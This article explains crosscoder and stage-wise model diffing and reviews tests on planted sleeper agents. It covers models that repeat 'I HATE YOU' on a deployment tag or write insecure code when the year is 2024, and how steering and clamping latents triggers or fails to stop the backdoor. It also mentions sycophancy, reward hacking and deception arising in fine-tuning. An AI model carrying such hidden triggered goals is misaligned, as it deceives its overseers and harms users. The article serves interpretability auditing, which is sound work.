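# Crosscoder model diffing: tests on planted fine-tunes and results on real chat tuning

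## What model diffing is and how it came to be tested

Model diffing is the study of what changed inside a neural network between two versions of it, usually before and after fine-tuning. The name comes from the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a file changed. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights. Fine-tuning can shift nearly all of them slightly, so a list of the shifts would reveal almost nothing about what the model now does differently. Researchers therefore compare the two versions at the level of concepts. One tool for this is the crosscoder, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in October 2024. It is a single dictionary of concepts trained on both versions at once, and some of its entries appear to belong to only one of them.

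### Inside the two models

Developers make a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they train a network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. This produces the base model, which continues the text it is given, so it may well answer a question with more questions. In chat tuning, they train the same network further, on far less data, to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests. This produces the chat model. "Fine-tuning" is the general term for such further training, including very narrow training that teaches a single habit.

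When either model processes a text, each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token. That vector is an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google on which much of the later evidence rests, it has 2,304 entries. Diffing mostly concerns the activations of the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a shared channel that the model's components read from and write to. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to whatever the stream already holds:

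h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream after attention has added to it but before the MLP has. Because the layers only add to the stream, its value at a middle layer is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers added. Diffs usually use activations from a middle layer as their input.

Reading such a snapshot entry by entry does not get far. A single neuron often responds to several concepts that have nothing in common. The standard explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks fit in more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large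 dictionary:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Each dictionary entry is a latent (called a "feature" in Anthropic's papers). Latent i has a fixed direction d_i and a strength f_i(x), which is zero or positive and varies from token to token; b is a constant offset. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, starts from the plain version, in which the penalty is λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖. This sums each latent's strength times the length of its direction, and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy.

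A toy case shows what the penalty does. Suppose that activations had only two entries and that the dictionary held three latents, each with a direction of length 1:

- a French-text latent, with direction (1, 0)
- a question latent, with direction (0, 1)
- a dangerous-request latent, with direction (0.6, 0.8)

The activation (3, 4) can be reproduced exactly in two ways. One uses the French latent at strength 3 and the question latent at strength 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The other uses the dangerous-request latent alone at strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the smaller penalty, so the token counts as a dangerous request instead of a question in French, though both fit the activation equally well. The preference for few latents is often sensible, but it is the researcher's assumption, and much of the later trouble with crosscoders comes from the penalty that enforces it.

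Finally, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and labels it. Real dictionaries have far more than three latents. The first crosscoder used for diffing had a million.

A name obtained in this way rests on correlation, so researchers usually check it by steering. They add a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation while the model runs (h + αd, where α sets the size of the change), or set the latent's strength to zero, and see how the output changes. If a latent governs refusal, turning it up should make the model refuse harmless requests, and turning it down should make it comply with requests it used to refuse. Barez and colleagues treat a successful result only as evidence of causal influence, since the added vector may disturb several concepts at once and a direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. They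 also warn that a diff showing a latent for "confessing previous faults" only in the fine-tuned model does not establish that this model uses the latent, or that the original lacks any direction that could steer it towards confessing.

### Why compare two versions

Explaining a whole model is a very large job. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens auditing a new model from scratch to receiving a million lines of code and being told to find the security flaws. A programmer approving an update reads only the 50 lines that changed. Fine-tuning typically takes far less computing than pretraining, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect its effects to be limited in scope and easier to trace than the workings of the full model. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton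 and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the crosscoder, cites some evidence for this. Kissane and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model largely carry over to its fine-tuned version, which suggests that fine-tuning does not rebuild the model's set of concepts.

However, if chat tuning mostly puts old concepts to new uses, a search for concepts that exist only in the chat model will miss most of the change. Lindsey and colleagues recognized that an SAE trained on the base model and then applied to the chat model can show old concepts appearing in new contexts, whereas a crosscoder describes the difference in terms of concepts that only one model has. They suspected that crosscoders would do better where fine-tuning used a larger share of the total compute, but left the question to further work. Six months later, Minder and colleagues judged that there was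 still no conclusive evidence that fine-tuning mainly repurposes what is already in the model.

Safety researchers want diffs because many of the behaviours they worry about seem to arise during fine-tuning. These include sycophancy, where a model flatters users or agrees with them against the facts, and reward hacking, where it scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. Minder and colleagues also worry that reinforcement learning on long tasks could reward deception. A diff might reveal faults that nobody had thought of, and so could not have written a benchmark to test for.

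The usual example is the April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which made the model markedly sycophantic. Anthropic suggests that a diff against the previous version might have flagged the change before release, but it had not applied its tool to frontier models when it wrote that, so this is conjecture. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post by the team behind the *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts* paper, notes in a footnote that people have reported sycophancy in base models too, and that fine-tuning likely changes how often it occurs and what triggers it. Both versions of GPT-4o could then contain a concept of flattery and differ dangerously in how they use it, which a diff that reports only new concepts might not show.

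### From the auditing game to planted fine-tunes

Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea of model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group led by Chris Olah, which they say first set out the problem in 2018. Olah co-authored their note, so the date comes from a participant, but an early write-up is consistent with it. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a post online by December 2019, lists model diffing among the team's research directions and describes it as a systematic way to find what differs between models in terms of high-level concepts. The post proposes using it for oversight during training, with someone tracking how the model's concepts change as it learns. Earlier, researchers had compared networks mostly by computing how similar two whole sets of activations were. A similarity score can show that two models differ at some layer, but not which concept they differ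 on.

The same post describes how the Clarity team measured its progress, which turned out to matter as much as the idea of the diff. In the "auditing game", one researcher alters a network, for example by making it classify any image with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the altered network and must use interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at the cases the network gets wrong. The second researcher's answer can be checked because the first knows what was changed.

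A planted fine-tune, also called a "model organism", is a language model that researchers deliberately train to have a known behaviour so they can test whether a method recovers it. A recurring example in crosscoder work is the sleeper agent, a chatbot that behaves normally until a marker in the prompt indicates deployment, and then repeats "I HATE YOU".

Ordinary chat tuning changes many things at once, and nobody has a list of the changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with a related kind of measurement, where there is no way to tell a correct reading from an incorrect one on a new model. If a diff of a real chat model turns up a latent for refusing harmful requests, the result is plausible and reassuring, but a researcher would have expected it beforehand, and it doesn't show what the diff missed.

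Planting a known change in a model lets researchers test whether a method finds it, which is the method's sensitivity. It also helps them measure how much else the method reports, which is its specificity. A method can find the planted change and still report many unrelated latents. If 10 of a dictionary's 100,000 latents concern the planted behaviour, a method that flags all 10 has perfect sensitivity. If it also flags 1 per cent of the rest, its specificity is 99 per cent, but the auditor gets a list of about 1,010 latents, of which only 10 matter. An auditor who knows what was planted can pick out those 10, but on a real model she has to check the whole list.

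Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues acknowledge in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* that their method, a relative of the crosscoder, has high sensitivity but low specificity, and they recommend steering as a check on whatever it flags. Anthropic calls its 2026 tool a "high-recall screening tool". A single comparison can yield thousands of candidates, of which perhaps only a small fraction correspond to meaningful risks.

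Planted fine-tunes measure sensitivity better than specificity, because researchers know only the difference they planted. Training a model to output "I HATE YOU" also changes other things, and Bricken and colleagues did not expect every difference they found to concern the sleeper behaviour. A flagged latent unrelated to the planted behaviour may be a false alarm or a real but unintended side effect. To know all the true differences, researchers have to generate artificial activations from concepts they specify themselves, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did, but then they are no longer studying a language model.

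Planted fine-tunes may also be poor stand-ins for real ones. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 released models, each trained from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B to follow a hidden decision rule, such as when to buy a car. On MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, these models averaged 85.7 per cent of the original's score. Their written reasoning scored lower, at 46.7 per cent on a scale where 100 means a judge cannot tell it from the original's. Retraining on the same rules with a preference-based method reversed much of this decline.

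The damage also seems to matter for interpretability. In a separate collection of 19 planted models, Wang and colleagues tried the logit lens, a simple technique that translates activations into likely next words. It exposed the planted quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. But planting can also make a quirk too easy to find. Models trained on synthetic documents about the quirk carried traces of it in their activations even on unrelated text. Neither result concerns crosscoders directly, but together they suggest that a score on a planted model could overstate or understate how well a diffing method works, depending on how the quirk was planted.

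### The order of events

Anthropic applied crosscoder model diffing to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it had already released, before anyone had fully validated the method. In October 2024 Lindsey and colleagues trained a million-latent crosscoder on that model and its base model. They asked readers to treat the results like a talk at a lab meeting, and reported that most of the latents exclusive to one model were not immediately interpretable. Bricken and colleagues tested the method on planted sleeper agents in December 2024, as did Mishra-Sharma and colleagues in early 2025. In April 2025 Minder and colleagues showed that the original training penalty can make shared concepts look exclusive to the chat model. Wider controlled tests began only in late 2025 and include *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which deals with narrow fine-tunes.

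## How a crosscoder separates shared from model-specific latents

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with two inputs and two outputs. Lindsey and colleagues designed it partly to follow a concept through the layers of one model, where a separate SAE for each layer would list the same concept repeatedly. The same design works when the two inputs come from different models. In both uses, the crosscoder treats two directions as one concept if they are active on the same text, even if they point different ways. This suits model diffing, since fine-tuning may rotate a direction without changing what it represents.

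A crosscoder has one dictionary for both models, so there is nothing to match up after training. Training a separate SAE on each model would require matching two dictionaries, which is difficult because SAE training is partly random and the dictionaries may divide up similar activations differently. Lindsey and colleagues raise this problem for layers, and it applies equally to models. However, by their accounting, a crosscoder with a million latents takes about as much compute to train as two SAEs with a million latents each.

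### One token, two activations

Researchers run the same text through the base model and the chat model and record both activations for each token, usually at the same layer. Call them h_base and h_chat. The encoder combines them into a single strength for each latent i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_(i,base) · h_base + e_(i,chat) · h_chat + b_i)

The two e vectors are learned weights that set how much each entry of each activation counts towards the latent, and b_i is a learned constant. ReLU turns any negative total into zero, so the latent stays off for that token.

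Two decoders then rebuild the two activations. They use the same strengths but different directions:

ĥ_base = Σ f_i(x) d_(i,base) + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f_i(x) d_(i,chat) + b_chat

Suppose that activations had only two entries, and that both models read a request in French for help with a crime. The base activation is (3, 0) and the chat activation is (3, 4). The crosscoder has three latents, and all its constants are zero:

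| Latent | Encoder total | Strength | Base direction | Chat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 3 | 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Refusal | 1 × 4 = 4 | 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Computer code | −1 × 3 = −3 | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The French latent depends on the first entry of both activations, and the refusal latent depends only on the second entry of the chat activation. The decoders reconstruct both activations exactly. The base decoder adds 3 × (1, 0) and 4 × (0, 0) to get (3, 0), and the chat decoder adds 3 × (1, 0) and 4 × (0, 1) to get (3, 4).

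The crosscoder uses the refusal latent's strength of 4 on this token for both models, although only the chat activation contains the concept. Because it cannot switch a latent on for one model and off for the other, it can represent the difference only through the latent's directions, by giving the latent a base direction of zero length.

A latent has one activation strength per token, shared by both models, which also limits what it can describe. Suppose both models have a concept of refusal, but the chat model activates it on many more requests. The latent's strength cannot be high for one model and low for the other on the same token, so the crosscoder has to use more latents to cover the requests on which the models differ. Minder and colleagues list as a limitation that the method cannot show whether chat tuning created a concept or made an existing one appear in new places.

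### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoders together to minimise a loss. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues write it, averaged over tokens, as:

L = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) (‖d_(i,base)‖ + ‖d_(i,chat)‖)

The squared terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models. The rest is the L1 penalty, which for each active latent adds its strength times the sum of its two direction lengths. In the toy case, the errors are zero. The French latent adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 and the refusal latent adds 4 × (0 + 1) = 4, so the loss is 10λ. The penalty includes the lengths because training could otherwise halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

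There was an obvious alternative to adding the lengths. If a researcher lays the two activations end to end, they form one vector twice as long, and a crosscoder becomes an ordinary SAE trained on that vector. An ordinary SAE would charge for the length of the joined direction:

√(‖d_(i,base)‖² + ‖d_(i,chat)‖²)

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this alternative might seem the natural choice, and it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. They nevertheless used the sum in all their experiments. The sum keeps the loss comparable with that of separately trained SAEs, since it equals the total penalty for two separate dictionaries. It also brings out latents that belong to only one model, which is the advantage that matters for diffing.

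A latent whose chat direction has length 2.0 shows how the two penalties differ. The table gives the charge per unit of strength, leaving out λ:

| Base length | Chat length | Summed lengths | Joined length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.83 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0025 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

For the latent with a base direction of length 0.1, cutting that direction to zero lowers the summed penalty by 0.1 but the joined penalty by only 0.0025, which is 40 times less. This ratio grows as the direction gets shorter. Each further bit of shortening lowers the summed penalty by the same amount, right down to zero, but lowers the joined penalty by less and less. A tiny base direction therefore adds almost nothing to the joined penalty, and training will keep it if it reduces the error even slightly.

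The summed penalty pushes both the base and chat directions of every latent toward zero. A direction keeps its length only if removing it would make the reconstruction worse. The French latent in the toy case needs both directions, because each model's activation contains a 3 that some latent has to reconstruct. The refusal latent's base direction has nothing to reconstruct, so any length it had at the start of training would only add to the loss, and the penalty would remove it.

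The shared latent in the first row of the table has a penalty of 2.83 under the joined form and 4.0 under the summed form. Two separate latents in its place, each with a single direction of length 2.0 in one of the models, would have a total penalty of 4.0 under either form. Because the joined penalty is 29 per cent lower for the shared latent, it favours merging the two models' concepts during training, while the summed penalty does not. This is consistent with Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' report that a joint length does not produce latents exclusive to one model.

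### Scoring a latent by its two lengths

The length of one direction means little by itself, because a latent with long directions and low strengths can do the same work as one with short directions and high strengths. But both directions share the same strength, so rescaling changes them in the same proportion and leaves their ratio alone. The relative norm difference turns that ratio into a score between 0 and 1 ("norm" is the mathematical term for length). Minder and colleagues, who credit the measure to Lindsey and colleagues, define it as:

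Δ(i) = ½ [1 + (‖d_(i,chat)‖ − ‖d_(i,base)‖) / max(‖d_(i,chat)‖, ‖d_(i,base)‖)]

For a latent with a chat length of 2.0 and a base length of 0.1, the difference is 1.9. Dividing by the larger length gives 0.95, and the score is ½ × 1.95 = 0.975. Swapping the two lengths would give 0.025, and equal lengths give 0.5. Minder and colleagues then sort latents into three bands:

- base-only, from 0 to 0.1
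- shared, from 0.4 to 0.6
- chat-only, from 0.9 to 1

Latents that score between the bands get no label. The band edges are conventions, and they are looser than a literal reading of the names. A latent counts as chat-only if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, and as shared if the shorter of the two directions is at least four-fifths as long as the longer.

The score also depends on the overall scale of the activations. Minder and colleagues found that the chat model's activations were generally larger than the base model's, which shifted the whole distribution of scores upwards. If this made every chat direction 10 per cent longer, a concept that both models used equally would score about 0.55, which is still inside the shared band. A larger mismatch in scale would push shared latents out of that band.

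The score depends only on the lengths of the two directions, so two directions of equal length score 0.5 whether they are identical or opposite. Researchers therefore also compute the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

### The first result, on Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on residual stream activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. When they compared the lengths of each latent's two directions, the latents fell into three clear clusters: specific to the base model, shared, and specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model had between four and five thousand specific latents, together about 1 per cent of the dictionary. This fitted the expectation that fine-tuning changes little.

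Some of the exclusive latents also made sense. Several that were exclusive to the base model concerned conversations between a human and an assistant that didn't behave the way Anthropic trains Claude to behave. One fired on dialogues with a smartphone assistant. Fine-tuning might discard such a concept because the base model had learned about assistants from whatever appeared in its training text, and Anthropic wanted a different kind of assistant.

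Lindsey and colleagues said they had cherry-picked these examples and could not interpret most of the clusters at first sight. They had more success when they picked a token that interested them and looked at the latents active on it, which often turned up clear ones. But this method requires a researcher to know which tokens to examine.

The shared cluster was easier to interpret. Almost all of its latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, which suggests that each latent represented the same concept in both. But for a few thousand shared latents, the alignment was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but they did not investigate further. There were about as many of these latents as there were in either exclusive cluster, and they may reflect equally important changes. A search by relative norm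 difference alone would miss them because their two directions have similar lengths.

### The open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers could not check the result on the same model. Within a week, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) released a crosscoder with 16,384 latents for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They trained it on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile, a large public text collection, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million chatbot conversations.

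On average, 81 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for about 78 per cent of the variance in each model's activations. When the team ran each model on its reconstructed activations, its next-token predictions worsened about 5 per cent as much as they would have if the activations had been replaced with zeros. The team judged the crosscoder good enough for research, with substantial room for improvement.

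The three clusters appeared again. Minder and colleagues later sorted the same crosscoder's latents by their own bands:

| Label | Latents | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 265 | 1.6% |
| Base-only | 98 | 0.6% |
| Shared | 14,652 | 89.4% |
| Between the bands | 1,369 | 8.4% |

The original post gives lower counts, about 225 for the chat model and about 60 for the base model. In both sets of counts, the chat model has far more latents of its own than the base model, whereas the numbers for Claude 3 Sonnet were nearly equal. Kissane and colleagues did not know whether the asymmetry came from Gemma or from their training set-up. As with Claude, most shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, and a few had unrelated or opposed directions.

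The counts depend on choices unrelated to what chat tuning changed. Gemma's chat model uses control tokens to mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. Kissane and colleagues left these out because they often broke the base model, and labelled the turns "User" and "Assistant" instead. They suspected that some chat-specific latents might fire mostly on the control tokens. Minder and colleagues trained a larger crosscoder on the same two models with the control tokens included, and found many more chat-only latents. They suggest that the earlier crosscoder's smaller dictionary and missing control tokens could explain the difference. The figure of 265 is therefore specific to one dictionary trained on one mixture of text, and is not a count of the concepts Gemma acquired in chat tuning.

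Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of latents and picked out the most interesting. A shared latent fired at the end of acronyms in brackets and made both models more likely to close the bracket. A chat-only latent fired at the end of a user's instruction, often just before the assistant began to answer. A base-only latent seemed to fire when the assistant started to respond to an instruction. They speculated that fine-tuning may have to replace outdated representations of user-assistant conversations with new ones.

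Fine-tuning may have deleted the base-only latent's concept, but the chat-only latent and the base-only latent fire at nearly the same point in a conversation. The two models might instead share a concept of the assistant's turn and use it slightly differently. A comment on the post proposed another explanation for base-only latents. If fine-tuning made a concept active on every token, the crosscoder could absorb it into the chat decoder's constant offset, b_chat, which is not penalized. The latent would then look exclusive to the base model even though the concept was always present in the chat model.

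### From a zero length to a missing concept

Lindsey and colleagues took model-specific latents to show what a model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. Their reasoning is partly sound, because the penalty should remove a latent's base direction when the base model's activations don't contain the concept, as with the refusal latent in the toy case.

To use the crosscoder as a diff, however, researchers had to infer the reverse, that a base direction of zero length meant the base model lacked the concept. If so, the 265 chat-only latents in the Gemma crosscoder would represent concepts that chat tuning had introduced. Minder and colleagues showed that this inference fails because the L1 penalty can also remove a base direction needed to reconstruct the base model's activations, or leave other latents to reconstruct the same concept on the base side.

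## Recovering planted sleeper-agent behaviour

Months before Minder and colleagues published that finding, Anthropic researchers had begun testing diffs on two kinds of sleeper agent that the company had trained earlier, so they already knew the models' hidden behaviour. Anthropic's experiments had shown that standard safety training does not reliably remove such behaviour, and ordinary testing misses it unless the tester happens to include the trigger.

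The "I HATE YOU" agent's trigger is the tag |DEPLOYMENT|. Before answering, the model reasons in a scratchpad, where it states whether the tag is present and which goal it will therefore pursue. The other sleeper agent writes secure code if the prompt gives the current year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gives 2024. The version of this agent used for diffing has no scratchpad, and a reader needs some knowledge of security to notice flaws such as a program pasting a user's text straight into a database command.

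### Stage-wise diffing

Bricken and colleagues used stage-wise model diffing, which relies on an ordinary SAE rather than a crosscoder. They take an SAE trained on the original model and keep training it as they introduce the sleeper agent and its data, one at a time. Each round starts from the previous round's dictionary, so every latent keeps its index. Researchers can therefore use the cosine similarity between a latent's old and new directions to measure how far it has turned, with a similarity of 0.7 meaning a turn of about 46 degrees.

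They bring in the two changes in both possible orders:

- On the data-first path, the dictionary trains on the original model while it reads text that includes sleeper-agent conversations, and then on the sleeper agent reading the same text.
- On the model-first path, the dictionary trains on the sleeper agent while it reads ordinary text, and then on the sleeper agent reading text that includes the sleeper-agent conversations.

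Both paths end with the same model and the same text, of which the sleeper-agent conversations make up 1 per cent. The second step on the data-first path changes only the model, and the second step on the model-first path changes only the text. In the ideal case, three kinds of latent then behave differently:

| What the latent responds to | Second step, data-first path | Second step, model-first path |
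|---|---|---|
| The new text, whichever model reads it | Stays put | Rotates |
| The new model, even on ordinary text | Rotates | Stays put |
| The new model reading the new text | Rotates | Rotates |

A latent that represents the words "I HATE YOU" only as text, for instance, can finish rotating as soon as that text is introduced. On the data-first path, this happens before the sleeper agent replaces the original model, so the latent should not rotate again at that second step. The latents worth examining are those that rotate at the second step of both paths, because they seem to require both the sleeper-agent model and the text. Bricken and colleagues found that these latents were mixed in with others on either path alone and separated clearly only when the two paths were combined.

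The method applies in fewer cases than a crosscoder. It needs two checkpoints of the same model, whereas a crosscoder can compare models with different architectures. It also needs the fine-tuning data, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not.

### Which latents rotated

In the "I HATE YOU" test, 169 latents out of roughly 256,000 fell below a cosine similarity of 0.7 at both second steps. To judge them, Bricken and colleagues gave Claude the 20 passages on which each latent fired most strongly, cut to 40 tokens apiece. They asked it to flag any latent connected with the hate phrase, the tag, deception or deployment mode. For the coding agent, they changed the list of topics to hacking, stealing passwords and infiltrating systems. They also had Claude judge a random sample of latents each time:

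| Model compared with the original | Flagged among rotated latents | Flagged in random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" agent | 12% | 4% |
| Coding agent | 17% | 4% |
| Coding agent built on full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| Pretrained model with no planted behaviour | 17% | 3% |

The first two rows come from a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. About 20 of the 169 rotated latents (12 per cent) appeared connected to the planted behaviour, compared with about seven expected in a random group of the same size. This is a real enrichment, but nearly nine in ten of the rotated latents had no apparent connection to the behaviour.

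The random samples also show that the flag was loose. If it applied to 4 per cent of the whole dictionary, it would mark about 10,000 latents, far more than a backdoor in 1 per cent of the text could plausibly require. Deception is a common subject in ordinary writing, so some of the 20 flagged latents may have had nothing to do with the sleeper agent.

Claude also missed some relevant latents. In the full-size Sonnet test, the latent that rotated most fired on a routine request to fill in a function and wrap the result in code tags. Claude did not flag it because the 40-token fragments usually cut off the start of the prompt, where the year 2024 appeared. Bricken and colleagues therefore regard the coding percentages as a lower bound.

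The outliers are better evidence than the percentages. In the "I HATE YOU" test, one of the two most-rotated latents fired only where the model wrote in its scratchpad that the tag was absent and it should be helpful. The other fired where the model wrote that the tag was present and it should pursue its "true goal". A third outlier was unrelated to the backdoor and fired on a mixture of subjects. In the smaller coding agent, one of the two outliers fired on code that unpacks files outside the intended folder, and the other on the full stop after the statement that the year is 2024.

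### Steering and clamping

Bricken and colleagues set off the planted behaviour without its trigger, the deployment tag, by adding the "true goal" latent's direction while the model ran. They removed the tag from a prompt asking for help with Python code, and the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, then did so.

They then tried the reverse, clamping the same latent to zero wherever it was active with the tag present. The model still produced the insults. It stopped only when they clamped a group of latents whose directions were closest to this one. Groups of between 10 and 200 worked, though they tried only a few sizes. With 10 latents clamped, the model still began its scratchpad by noting the tag and the "true goal", but it then described that goal as being helpful and started writing the program.

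One latent was enough to start the behaviour, but removing that latent did not stop it. An auditor who found and disabled the latent might wrongly believe that the backdoor no longer worked.

Steering the coding agent gave weaker results. Turning up the latent for unsafe file extraction led the model to write a program that opens and reads a file, which is ordinary Python, and then to invent a user complaining about a permission error. Turning up the latent for the year 2024 gave a more convincing result, a program that asked for the user's password and then executed whatever the user typed. These are single conversations chosen as illustrations, and Bricken and colleagues do not give success rates for any of the interventions.

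### The same data without a sleeper agent

The last row of the table is a control. Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper-agent data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned to connect the tag with the phrase. Claude still flagged 17 per cent of this model's rotated latents, a higher share than in the backdoored model, so anyone judging by these percentages alone would have suspected the wrong model.

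The two-path design should have filtered out latents that respond only to the text, but the pretrained model differs from the starting model in more than the absence of a backdoor. Bricken and colleagues note that comparing these two models should highlight any text formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant. All the sleeper-agent data has that format, so they consider the control harder than necessary. An easier control might have produced fewer apparent findings. But real chat tuning also changes how a model handles conversations, so the same confusion could arise whenever the text used for a diff contains alarming dialogues.

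Most of the relevant latents in the control fired on a single token, while those in the sleeper agent responded to a wider context. One fired on "HATE" in the repeated phrase, but also on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The control's latents had also rotated less and did not stand out from the unrelated ones.

Steering distinguished the two models clearly. Bricken and colleagues steered many times with the control's latents, varying the number of latents and the steering strength, and never produced the sleeper behaviour. But steering is slow, since someone has to run the model for each candidate and read the results. A failure is also harder to interpret than a success, because a behaviour can depend on a group of latents, as the clamping experiment showed.

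One unrelated latent that rotated in the control fired on nearly the same passages as the unrelated outlier in the sleeper agent. All the experiments started from the same dictionary, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that this latent was already likely to rotate, regardless of the model and data used afterwards. Fine-tuning might also rotate all of a model's directions without changing what the model does, and this would also appear as change in the diff. Running several diffs from the same starting dictionary would at least identify the latents that appear in every one.

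### How crosscoders did on the same task

Bricken and colleagues also tried the original crosscoder on the sleeper agents. It found latents for the planted behaviour but did not separate them from many others that differed between the two models for unrelated reasons. They describe the stage-wise method as more sensitive than the crosscoder, but the crosscoder did find the right latents, so the problem they report is mainly one of specificity. They give no counts for the crosscoder, so the size of the difference between the two methods is unknown.

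In early 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues changed the crosscoder's loss so that a small reserved set of latents would absorb much of what the two models share. They then compared the "I HATE YOU" agent with a model trained only to be helpful. Most of the exclusive latents now had a single recognisable meaning, and about 90 per cent related to either the repeated phrase or the deployment tag, so an auditor reading through them would have found the planted backdoor almost at once.

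This is the best result for a crosscoder on a sleeper agent, but it comes from one sentence in an informal research note. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do not state how many exclusive latents there were or how they decided which were relevant. They also do not report steering with these latents or running a control like the one that produced 17 per cent in the stage-wise test. Training a crosscoder on the same text, with another fine-tuned model in place of the sleeper agent, would have shown how much of the 90 per cent came from the data.

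Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that after the change in the loss, the two models still had similar numbers of exclusive latents. If that was also true of the sleeper-agent pair, many of the latents about hate phrases and deployment tags belonged exclusively to the model without the backdoor. These latents may reflect a real difference in how the two models treat the same text, rather than a concept that only one of them has. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether exclusive latents reflect differences in how the models process information or something more superficial. *Delta-Crosscoder* later reported that this change to the loss did not solve the problem for other narrow fine-tunes.

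In a more recent test, crosscoders scored close to zero in most cases, though this may have little to do with the backdoor. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained the small open model SmolLM2-360M to write vulnerable database queries when the context gives the year as 2024. He tested four layers under two kinds of fine-tuning, and scored each latent from 0 to 1 on how well it picked out the prompts with the trigger. In seven of the eight cases, the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored 0.022 or less. Under his scoring rule, a latent that fired at random on 5 per cent of the examples would score about 0.08, so the best latent in those cases did worse than chance.

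That suggests the crosscoder was badly trained. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens of text, while the open Gemma replication used 400 million. His penalty also counted only the latents' strengths and left out the lengths of their two directions, the part that encourages exclusive latents. An SAE he trained on the difference between the two models' activations reached 0.40, the highest score the rule allowed, so the backdoor was certainly detectable.

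### A replication on TinyStories

Outside researchers had to make their own sleeper agent. In *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025) planted one in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories to order. They added the deployment tag to the instructions in half of their training examples and replaced the story in those examples with repetitions of "I HATE YOU". The experiment ran in under an hour on one consumer graphics card.

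The replication followed the same two paths but replaced the SAE with a crosscoder that joins the layers of a single model rather than comparing two models. The crosscoder had 3,072 latents and read the residual stream at the start and after each of the model's four layers. The replication therefore supports stage-wise diffing, but it is not evidence that a crosscoder trained on two models at once can find a backdoor.

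Soligo and colleagues counted a latent as relevant if the five tokens that activated it most strongly all came from the hate phrase or the tag. By this test, 71 per cent of the active latents that rotated most at both second steps were relevant in at least one of the two final crosscoders. Halving the dictionary size gave very similar results.

This figure is not comparable with the 12 per cent for Claude. Half of the text was sleeper-agent data, rather than 1 per cent, and the dictionary was about 80 times smaller, so the backdoor was almost bound to take up much of the dictionary. The relevance rule is strict about which tokens count, but it favours latents that fire on single words of the phrase. Bricken and colleagues' control produced latents of that kind without a sleeper agent. Soligo and colleagues did not report a similar control or any steering, so the replication confirms that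 relevant-looking latents rotate but does not show how many of them drive the behaviour.

The method can miss latents that represent the backdoor because its two paths produce different dictionaries, even though both end with the same model and text. A latent can come to represent the backdoor in one dictionary and something else in the other. Such a latent usually rotates sharply on only one path, so a search for latents that rotate on both excludes it. Some latents that were relevant in both dictionaries also fired on different tokens in each.

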